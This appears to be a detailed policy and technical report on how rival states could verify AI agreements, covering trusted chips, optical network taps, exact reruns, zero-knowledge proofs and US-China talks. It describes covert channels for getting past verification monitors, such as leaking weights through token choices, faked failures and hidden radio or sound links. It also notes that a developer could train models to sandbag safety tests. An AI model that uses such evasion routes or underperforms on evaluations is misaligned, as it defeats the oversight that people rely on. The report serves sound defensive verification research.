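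They also suggest using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of repeated blocks whose connections the user sets after manufacture. Its regular structure may make it easier to compare with a reference. A and B could also choose among equivalent layouts after delivery, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which blocks would handle the keys.

A and B would still need to inspect the module's silicon, make its keys and approve its updates. Ansari points out that putting all enforcement in one enclosed processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The processor may also read A's models before it encrypts them. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so one compromised module could read everything its approved senders transmit to the group.

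B would worry most about what the module might miss. A module outside the accelerator can request data from the accelerator's memory, but the response passes through parts that A could alter, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake it. The memory chiplet avoids some of those parts, but it has to go inside the accelerator's package, so A and B would again depend on whoever assembles the accelerator. A module placed further out is easier to make separately but receives less reliable information.

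### Should the rules be narrow or open-ended?

How much the module has to do depends on the rule it enforces. To enforce a rule that no more than 500 accelerators may exchange data, for example, the module only has to control encryption keys and check a list of devices. It doesn't need to interpret A's code, and B doesn't need to trust the accelerator's performance counters.

Such a limit can still slow large-scale training considerably. At the H100's maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, A's ten thousand accelerators could do 10^26 operations in 58 days. A group of 500 would need more than three years. The rule is crude because it would also block large jobs that the agreement allows. The interlocks would also have to stop A from carrying half-trained models between groups. The licence-checking blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* show that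 a narrow task can need little circuitry, though they sit inside the accelerator rather than in a separate module.

Checking an open-ended rule means determining what a workload is for, such as whether A is using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, or whether the training data would help someone make biological weapons. Even a compact record of A's operations would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or 8.6 terabytes a day for the whole data centre, so the modules would have to divide the analysis.

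Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model inside the data centre could review these records. B would then have to trust the model's judgement and the hardware running it, which is much more to trust than a small security chip. A can alter a forbidden job until it passes if the software is public, but can't be sure it has no backdoor if it is secret. A partial solution is to keep the old records and recheck them with better software, so A would risk exposure years later.

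For A and B's agreement, a narrow module could help show that no training run had exceeded the size limit. The safety tests are harder to verify. A module could confirm that a particular model took a particular test, but a developer could have trained the model to underperform, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. A and B might do better to keep the modules narrow and have inspectors from both sides supervise the tests on separate equipment.

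## Can AI data centres be checked without any processor that both sides trust?

A and B may not need to share a chip if each can check A's data centre with its own processors. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has set out this approach in two designs from 2026. One, written with several co-authors, describes a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The other, Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, fits such a gateway into a larger system that also checks the work done inside the data centre. Each side relies only on processors it made, and the two sides jointly inspect only simple optical parts.

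The main optical part is a splitter, which gives a second party an exact copy of whatever passes along a cable. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues down both. It has no electronics, so it can't run software or store a key, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the second party from sending anything back.

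### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a model in A's data centre to summarise a document.

1. The request arrives encrypted. A's equipment decrypts it and passes it through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the packet fields that a sender can choose freely, using random numbers from commit-and-reveal, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides watch its output through splitters.
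3. B's network tap, a device that reads the traffic on the cable, hashes the contents. The hash then passes through a device of A's that re-sends it at regular times, so the tap can't hide a message in its timing or in the light itself. One splitter shows A what the tap sent, and another shows the tap what A's device passed on.
4. The model's answer leaves by the same route, so B gets a hash of that too. A recomputes the hashes to confirm that B received nothing else, and stores the request, the answer and the settings it used.
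5. Later, B picks some hashes at random and sends its choices through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. A puts the matching records into the room. Machines from A, B and a third party separately check the records against the hashes, rerun the model and apply the agreed rules.
7. The machines compare verdicts. If they agree, the room sends both governments one short message, normally just that the challenged records passed.

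B's tap therefore reads A's traffic unencrypted but can send home only hashes, and A sees every one of them.

A hash can still reveal a very short message. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each hash covered one token, B could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing a hundred packets together.

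Rerunning a large model takes a fast accelerator, which B may be unable to check. The draft proposes that B's small trusted machine give the accelerator the inputs but not the output that A claimed. A rigged accelerator then lacks the false answer it would need to return. This protection is weaker if A wrote the request, because A could hide the false answer in the prompt for the accelerator to extract. B would be safer with accelerators that A has never handled.

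### What could still get out?

B can rerun a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If A misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching it, but in a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, 0.1% of the work is still the output of 200 accelerators. If A misreports only 0.01% of its records, the chance falls to 27%.

The gateway is meant to stop A from getting the results of secret work out of the building. It doesn't directly prevent the work, but a secretly trained model is much less useful if it can't leave. The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random. If A fixes the random numbers in advance, B's rerun should pick the same tokens, but when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding differences between machines can change which one is picked. B has to accept either token, so A can use one to signal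 0 and the other to signal 1.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from earlier experiments, that this still lets about 0.1 bits leak per token. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second. A model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would leak in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and A controls every answer.

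A could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens can break off in 8,000 places, which gives A about 13 bits per failure. A cluster of that size should have about 96 real failures a day, so A could send only about a kilobit a day without raising the failure rate.

Hidden links that bypass the gateway may be a bigger problem. In experiments that MIRI surveyed, one team made ordinary memory chips emit radio signals that carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall, and another used sound to send 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel. MIRI proposes enclosures and jammers intended only to limit such signals to a few kilobits a second. Because B generates the jamming noise, its sensors can subtract that noise, unlike A's hidden receiver.

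| Route out of the data centre | Rate | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Token choices, 200,000 accelerators | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Sound through steel | 17 Mbit/s | 5.3 days |
| Token choices, A's ten thousand accelerators | 2 Mbit/s | 46 days |
| Radio from memory chips, through concrete | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |
| Hidden links after MIRI's defences | 5 kbit/s | 51 years |
| Faked hardware failures, 200,000 accelerators | 1 kbit a day | Millions of years |

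The last two rates are probably tolerable for whole models, but less reassuring for small, valuable results, such as the answer to one military question. The gateway also does not limit what A can send in, since anyone can type anything into a prompt.

### Making the rerun exact

If B's rerun matched A's original in every bit, A could no longer blame a changed token on rounding, and the largest leak would nearly close. Cankaya (2026) tested this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, using several Nvidia accelerators and ordinary software. Repeated runs were identical when the accelerator type, software, number format and division of work stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the parallel parts finished.

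A would therefore have to record five things:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among accelerators
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests it processed together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it takes one whole number per step.

B can repeat the work without the same accelerators. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of four Nvidia accelerator models. On one part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program's results matched the accelerator's in all 71 million numbers compared. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each with a much larger model would occupy about three server processors for a day without imitating the rounding, and at least ten times as many if the rounding is imitated.

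Exact reruns can also expose some hidden work. Adding an unreported request to a batch often changes the rounding in the other answers, so B could notice that A had understated the batch size. But batch size made no difference when the accelerators were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request there would not change the results. A could also switch to software that rounds the same way at every batch size, so B might have to insist on software whose rounding varies with batch size.

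All this concerns running models. Training is harder to check because training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers of leading models already tend to prefer repeatable methods. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading ones. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that one unrepeatable component would break the match, and that any software update could introduce one. After Cankaya replied, the commenter accepted that this was less of a problem for running models but maintained the objection for training.

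This is a serious gap for A and B because their agreement limits training. Cankaya suggests starting by checking running models and auditing finished ones until training checks are ready. B could then confirm that A's customers get answers only from models that passed the safety tests, but not that A had never trained a larger model.

### Has anyone tested the design?

No published test covers the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The parts look affordable. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash the traffic on four such links at once using an eighth of its circuits, and storing a year of output from 100,000 accelerators would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than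 1% of the data centre's cost.

Some of the parts needed for such checks now exist. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped physical network taps. A working tap shows that the traffic can be copied, but not that the whole system would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

The company Lucid Computing plans to have a government-funded institute attack a verification system on 16 Nvidia H100s over 18 months, and to publish the results even if the system fails. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status review by Amodo, which found that hostile testing of reruns had not started and that work on installing taps securely was not on track. Lucid's first version still depends on chip makers, because it uses attestations from trusted execution environments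 and records measurements of the traffic instead of its contents. It therefore won't settle whether A and B can check data centres without a processor they both trust.

### What does the design take for granted?

Without a trusted chip, much of the security depends on guards and inspectors. Cankaya's draft assumes that someone continuously watches who enters the data centre, what they touch and how the cables run, and that both sides inspect random samples of the optical parts. The sealed room needs stricter protection because B's machines there handle A's models and customer data, and the draft warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. B may be able to tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second from A's accelerators. The sealed room may be as small as three racks, which helps, but if A has fifty data centres, it may need fifty such rooms.

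B also can't use the gateway to learn anything about a data centre it doesn't know exists. Another commenter argued that the two sides would need at least a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agrees that undeclared data centres are a very important problem, but leaves it outside the design and thinks the solutions are more political than technical. Training spread across several declared data centres is also hard to check, though less so, because the traffic between them is too heavy to record in full and B would have to sample it at random.

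Even in a declared data centre, proving that the declared work was real doesn't prove that nothing else ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier that has a power meter and the data centre's declarations but no sensors on site. Once that verifier had checked the number format of the declared work, rerunning the work revealed almost nothing more about hidden work.

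B could fill the idle accelerators' memory with random data, leaving no room for a secret job, and then demand random pieces of it at short notice. A might keep the data on another machine, but fetching it would then take one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. According to Cankaya's draft, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably measure this difference.

Faults are also hard to tell from cheating. Suppose honest hardware faults spoil one record in ten thousand. B's 3,200 daily challenges would then raise a false alarm about every three days. If A misreported 0.1% of its records, B would see about three more alarms a day and could be fairly sure something was wrong. If A misreported one record in ten thousand, the alarms would only double, and A could blame a bad batch of parts.

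This problem is worse when B has to judge what a workload was for. The draft suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the sealed room, but commenters expected them to raise many false alarms. If an AI inspector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless records, B would get 32 false alarms a day. A could cheat rarely enough for the real alarms to blend in with the false ones, and wait for B to stop investigating. Simple rules, such as a list of approved models, avoid most of this problem.

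Faults can also hurt A. B could rig a machine to disagree with the others, and the failed check would send B one bit of information. A and B would need to agree on how many failed checks to allow before someone investigates.

### Other ways to avoid a shared processor

A and B could do the checking in one place. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) considers a data centre that states verify jointly. If both governments watched its construction and approved everything that went in, they would have one building to guard instead of a sealed room at every site. But A would have to send its records, and sometimes its models, out of its own data centres, which Cankaya's system avoids.

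Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses rerunning part of the declared work on hardware the verifier trusts. B would have no reason to doubt a result from its own machines. But A would have to load its model onto those machines, so it would want the same controls on what leaves the building. Cankaya's sealed room would essentially supply those controls.

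B could also limit how fast A's servers exchange data, without reading it. Servers training a model together must constantly share updates, while each can answer customers largely on its own. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators. Training produced about a gigabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering requests. They propose a limit of one megabyte a second.

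In tests, DiLoCo, a training method that shares updates only occasionally, cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send under the limit. Newer methods may need less traffic. In the prototype, software on A's own servers measured the traffic, so B would want a separate device on the cable. The limit is well suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs, but B can't use it to tell which model is running on A's servers.

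With zero-knowledge proofs, B would not need any machines in the sealed room. A would prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, and B would check the proof at home without seeing the model. Neither side would need to trust the other's processor or give it access to secrets. The two sides would still need the taps to establish which answers left the building.

Proving a model's computation is slow, but not hopelessly so. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself normally takes well under a second. Still, 30 A100s could produce 3,200 of these proofs in a day. If proving time keeps growing with the square root of model size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, producing as many proofs for a model a hundred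 times larger would take 300 A100s.

These proofs work on whole numbers, so they don't reproduce an accelerator's rounding. A would have to either accept a tolerance, which brings back some of the leak, or prove every rounding step, and nobody has measured how much more work that would take. Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture. Some rely on the kind of secret parameters that Zcash's participants had to destroy. Other versions avoid this and should also resist quantum computers, but their proofs are longer.

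If B trusts none of these methods, A can switch its chips off as a last resort. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that rival inspectors could confirm that accelerators have no power, but that A would lose the economic benefit of running existing models.

Baker and colleagues would combine six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Only the chip features require B to trust the accelerator. If each of the other five had an independent 30% chance of exposing a large secret training run, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would expose it. The real figure could be much lower, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Even so, several mediocre layers may deter A more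 than one excellent chip that B only partly trusts.

### Is a shared chip still worth building?

Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of developing processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya's draft cites dopant trojans and the long search for a trusted warhead detector as reasons, and adds that even a trusted processor would receive its data through a complicated transceiver that someone could have rigged. Others seem to be reaching a similar view. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in recent strategy discussions mostly agreed on a first product that uses separate devices and does not depend on trusting either side's chips.

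Aarne and Petrie, who developed the FlexHEG proposals, are more hopeful. They think rivals could come to accept a guarantee processor, given several years and a closely supervised factory. That is plausible for a small, simple chip, but for entire accelerators Cankaya's advice looks right.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon each approach could be in place. Cankaya wants equipment that states can soon add to the accelerators they already own, whereas guarantee processors would arrive in new accelerators and take years to become common. A guarantee processor could, however, stop a forbidden job from running, while a tap can reveal that A broke a rule.

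Without a shared chip, a state that trusts only chips made at home needs its own chip industry. The United States and China could probably both make a hashing device, but most other countries couldn't. They would have to believe one of the two or hope that the two weren't colluding. A small chip that many states had watched being made would give those countries a way to check.

Two governments that expect to check each other for decades will probably find engineers who understand both chip security and arms control harder to get than money. They could reasonably assign most of these engineers to taps, reruns and hostile testing now, and keep a smaller group working on a simple security chip that could later replace some of the guards.

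## Which international AI arrangements need a shared root of trust?

Whether A and B need a chip that both trust depends on what they want to agree on. They can set up a hotline without trusting any data from each other's machines. But they must both trust a chip that stops forbidden training automatically, because it acts before anyone can dispute what it detected. The table lists seven arrangements, starting with the one that depends least on a shared root of trust.

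| Arrangement | What A and B have to verify | Evidence without a shared chip | Cheating that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | That a warning really comes from the other government | Codes and equipment that each side supplies | Staying silent, warning late or misdescribing an incident |
| Exchanged safety practices | That a test works as described | Trials on each side's own models | Holding back the best tests, or not using them at home |
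| Declared data centres | That the list is complete | Satellites, power use, intelligence | Small or disguised sites |
| Counts of chips | How many accelerators exist and where they are | Sales records, factory visits, counts on site | Smuggled chips, or chips falsely reported lost |
| Limits on training runs | How much computing went into each model | Network taps and reruns, power use, interviews, whistleblowers | Training on hidden chips or across several sites |
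| Rules on how models are used | What each model did, and for whom | Reruns of sampled work, whistleblowers, evidence from victims | Running a copied model on a private or military machine |
| Chips that enforce rules | That nobody can bypass the chip or misuse it | Inspection before installation, but little afterwards | A secret way around the rules, or a secret off switch |

A shared chip would add little to the first four arrangements. It would help considerably with limits on training and rules on use, but only the last arrangement requires one.

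### Hotlines and exchanged practices

The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 is a rare case of rivals relying on the same cipher equipment. It used commercially available Norwegian machines. Each side made the key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. This arrangement was enough because both governments wanted the messages to arrive intact, and neither relied on the machines to monitor the other.

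If A doesn't use the hotline, B can't tell whether nothing has happened or A is hiding something. A may want to hide an incident because describing how a model escaped its controls could reveal what the model can do.

Exchanged safety practices are also easy to check, at least in part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Governments would handle the sensitive material, and unofficial dialogues would cover the rest. If one government gives another a test, the recipient can try it on a model it already knows to be dangerous, but it still won't know whether the first government uses the test itself.

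### Finding data centres and counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. It sorts them into methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its permission, and methods that need rules about the hardware. Satellite images, power monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little access, so B could start using them before A agreed to anything.

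They work best on large sites. An H100 accelerator uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A million of them would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to hide. A's ten thousand need about 14 megawatts, so their site could pass for a factory. If A hid 2,000 in a warehouse, they would need under 3 megawatts, and B would probably have to rely on sales records or an informant to find them.

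Sales records cover the chips that foreign firms sold to A, but not those made in A's own factories. B would need inspectors at those factories, or could estimate their output from A's purchases of manufacturing equipment.

Giving every chip a unique number makes inspections more powerful. If A has declared the number of each accelerator, an inspector who finds one with an undeclared number has found a violation without counting the rest. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia used this method, giving each missile and heavy bomber its own identifier and allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year. A could fool an inspector by copying a declared number onto an extra chip, but it would still have to hide that chip where nobody would find both it and the original.

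### Limits on training and rules on use

An article on War on the Rocks gives a demanding example of a limit on training. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips covered by the agreement, and would let each other monitor it. An undeclared or unmonitored run above that size would violate the agreement.

Chip counts make such a limit easier to enforce, because the number of hidden chips restricts how quickly A can train in secret. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand hidden H100s could reach it in 58 days at full speed, but 2,000 would need about 290 days. If B had a 5% chance each month of discovering the site, it would have about a 9% chance of finding the larger site before training finished, and about a 39% chance of finding the smaller one. The larger site would be easier to spot, so the chance of finding it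 would be higher than 9%.

Inside a declared data centre, B can tap network traffic and rerun computations, but both methods need guards on site. Checks on training are also less mature than checks on inference. A shared security chip could keep a continuous record with fewer people on site, but it would not help B with the 2,000 chips in the warehouse.

Rules on use are harder to verify because a single server may be enough to break them. A could copy an approved model to an intelligence agency's computer and use it for cyberattacks, and B could not detect this with satellites or power meters. Rules for military systems are harder still to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that detailed rules for mobile devices with AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. Even a perfectly trusted chip would not remove these obstacles, because few armed forces would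 let a rival inspect a drone before a battle.

### Why is enforcement different?

If a chip only reports, B can investigate a doubtful result by asking for another measurement, interviewing the operators or sending inspectors, and A can explain what went wrong. A false alarm then takes both sides some time to resolve. If the chip enforces the rule, the same false alarm stops A's work before anyone has looked into it.

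The consequences of sabotage differ even more. Suppose B has secretly kept a key to the chips in A's data centre. If the chips only report, B can steal whatever data they handle or forge evidence against A, which is serious but leaves the data centre running. If the chips can also lock the accelerators, B can wait for a military crisis and then shut down A's AI within minutes. A would have to plan for that even if B had no such key, perhaps by keeping a reserve of uncontrolled chips. B would then discover the reserve and suspect A of cheating.

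Enforcement has one clear advantage over verification, which only helps if somebody can act on the warning. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. Other governments knew this, but North Korea still tested a bomb in October 2006. If B learns on day 20 that A has begun a 58-day training run, B has 38 days to persuade or force A to stop. If the chips stopped the run automatically, B would not need to do anything.

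Aarne and Petrie draw the same distinction between agreements based on verification and agreements based on rules that the chips enforce through signed updates. The second kind must also specify who can veto an update. For A and B, reporting seems the better starting point wherever a violation takes weeks to complete. The case for enforcement is strongest where the damage happens faster than diplomats can respond.

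### When would both sides keep an agreement?

In an appendix to their 2025 report, Aarne and Petrie use game theory to argue that an agreement covering all AI chips could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about states' preferences and the risk of catastrophe. A small model with invented numbers shows what such a result depends on. It has five variables:

- *s* is what a state gains by keeping the agreement.
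- *W* is what it gains if it breaks the agreement and wins the race that follows.
- *L* is what it gains if it breaks the agreement and loses that race.
- *w* is its chance of winning.
- *r* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing.

The state does better by keeping the agreement if:

s > (1 − r) × [wW + (1 − w)L]

Say keeping the agreement is worth 50 (s), winning is worth 100 (W) and losing is worth 10 (L). With an even chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.8 × 55 = 44, which is less than 50, so the state keeps it. If its chance of winning rises to 70% and the risk stays the same, breaking the agreement is worth 58.4, so the state should break it. The table gives the value of breaking an agreement that is worth 50 to keep.

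| Chance of winning (w) | r = 5% | r = 20% | r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 44 | 33 |
| 70% | 69 | 58 | 44 |
| 90% | 86 | 73 | 55 |

The agreement is stable only if the condition holds for both states. If A has a 70% chance of winning and B has the other 30%, B would keep the agreement but A would not.

Verification reduces *w* because a state that is caught early gets a smaller head start. It only has to catch violations large enough to change who wins. Enforcement could reduce *w* further, since the chips of a state that walked out would stop working. But a secret off switch increases *w* for the state that controls it. If B's switch raised its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, breaking the agreement would be worth 73 to B instead of 44. If A suspected this, it might break the agreement first.

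What each government believes about AI matters as much as the hardware. The War on the Rocks article argues that both sides could want mutual warning if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. The prospect of a permanent lead favours breaking the agreement because it makes *W* very large. Fear of catastrophe can favour keeping it. At even odds, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should break the agreement, while one that puts it at 20% should keep it.

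### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

So far, AI arrangements between the US and China consist mostly of a proposed hotline and some talks. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. The US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

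During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that week, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In mid-November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

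The dialogue may also include exchanging safety practices. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said it would address how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them.

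The next day, Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This needs no verification as a statement of intent, but as a rule that each side could check, it would be among the hardest in the table to verify, since B can't tell from outside whether an officer made a decision or only pressed a button. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

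None of these published commitments mentions shared hardware or any other means of verification. The closest official text is *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief that advises governments without binding them. It calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification and discusses modified chip designs as one approach.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the two countries could check. The twelve authors include American, Chinese and European scholars. They treat verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. A shared chip would probably belong mainly to infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would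 trust, a more modest aim than building a chip that both would trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

A treaty with inspectors looks distant. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After the September agreement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

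### Countries outside the two blocs

Suppose a third country, state C, has no advanced chip industry and has bought 5,000 accelerators from a firm in B. C already depends on that firm for repairs and replacements. If an agreement requires the chips to produce reports, C also has to worry that B can read or forge those reports. If the agreement adds enforcement through the chips, B may be able to shut down C's hospitals and banks along with its AI research, and C has no comparable way to retaliate. A is partly protected against misuse of B's chips because B also needs something from A.

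A and B can't leave C out, because if their limit on training applied only at home, A's firms could rent accelerators in C. The US government already worries about this, and AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department's new restrictions of 16 November also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Because A and B need C's cooperation, C has some bargaining power before the agreement is signed, but much less afterwards.

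China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. If countries divide into buyers of American chips and buyers of Chinese chips, each supplier might offer to check its own customers. The other would have little reason to believe the results, because a supplier could use a friendly customer to hide its own training.

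Nuclear agreements suggest terms that C could ask for. The test ban treaty's monitoring network sends its data to all member states, so countries without spy satellites can draw their own conclusions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and in return requires those without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. C could similarly accept inspectors in exchange for guaranteed repairs and a place on the inspection teams. It should also insist that chips on its territory only report and have no off switch, since a promise not to misuse the switch is hard to enforce against a much stronger country.

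### Weak agreements first, or hardware first?

One view is that governments should begin with arrangements that need no shared chip and strengthen them later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if political support arrives. Chip registers and occasional inspections would suit this approach well, because A and B could inspect more often without redesigning anything.

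The opposing view is that work on joint hardware has to start before governments want it, because it takes so long. Petrie and Aarne estimate when manufacturers would need to start for accelerators with built-in security hardware to displace older ones in frontier development by the start of 2031. Their faster estimate gives them until spring 2027, while their slower one would have required a start in early 2023. *Verification for International AI Governance* also argues for research now, because it would reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security worries about it.

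Some of the AI industry agrees that the work is urgent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. Amodo has prototyped network taps, so it has an interest in funding for such tools. These figures may support verification tools without supporting a jointly trusted chip.

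Nuclear history supports the gradual approach, but the process was slow. The hotline came in 1963. The SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on each side's own satellites and other remote sensors, and the two superpowers did not agree to extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987, 24 years after the hotline. A and B can follow the same path if AI progress leaves them that long, but if they have only five years, they will have to start on the difficult parts before the easy agreements have built any trust.

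Joint hardware work is also politically difficult. The US government has kept chip controls out of the talks, and KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Trump doesn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even the safety dialogue is vulnerable to suspicion about access and verification. A proposal to design a chip together could easily look like an attempt to get the other side's technology, and might endanger the hotline if it came too early.

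Much of the research doesn't need a joint programme, though. An American laboratory could publish a design for a simple security chip built with an old manufacturing process and offer a prize to anyone who breaks it. A Chinese laboratory could do the same. Each side's engineers could then attack the other's design at home, several years before their governments had to decide whether to use either one.
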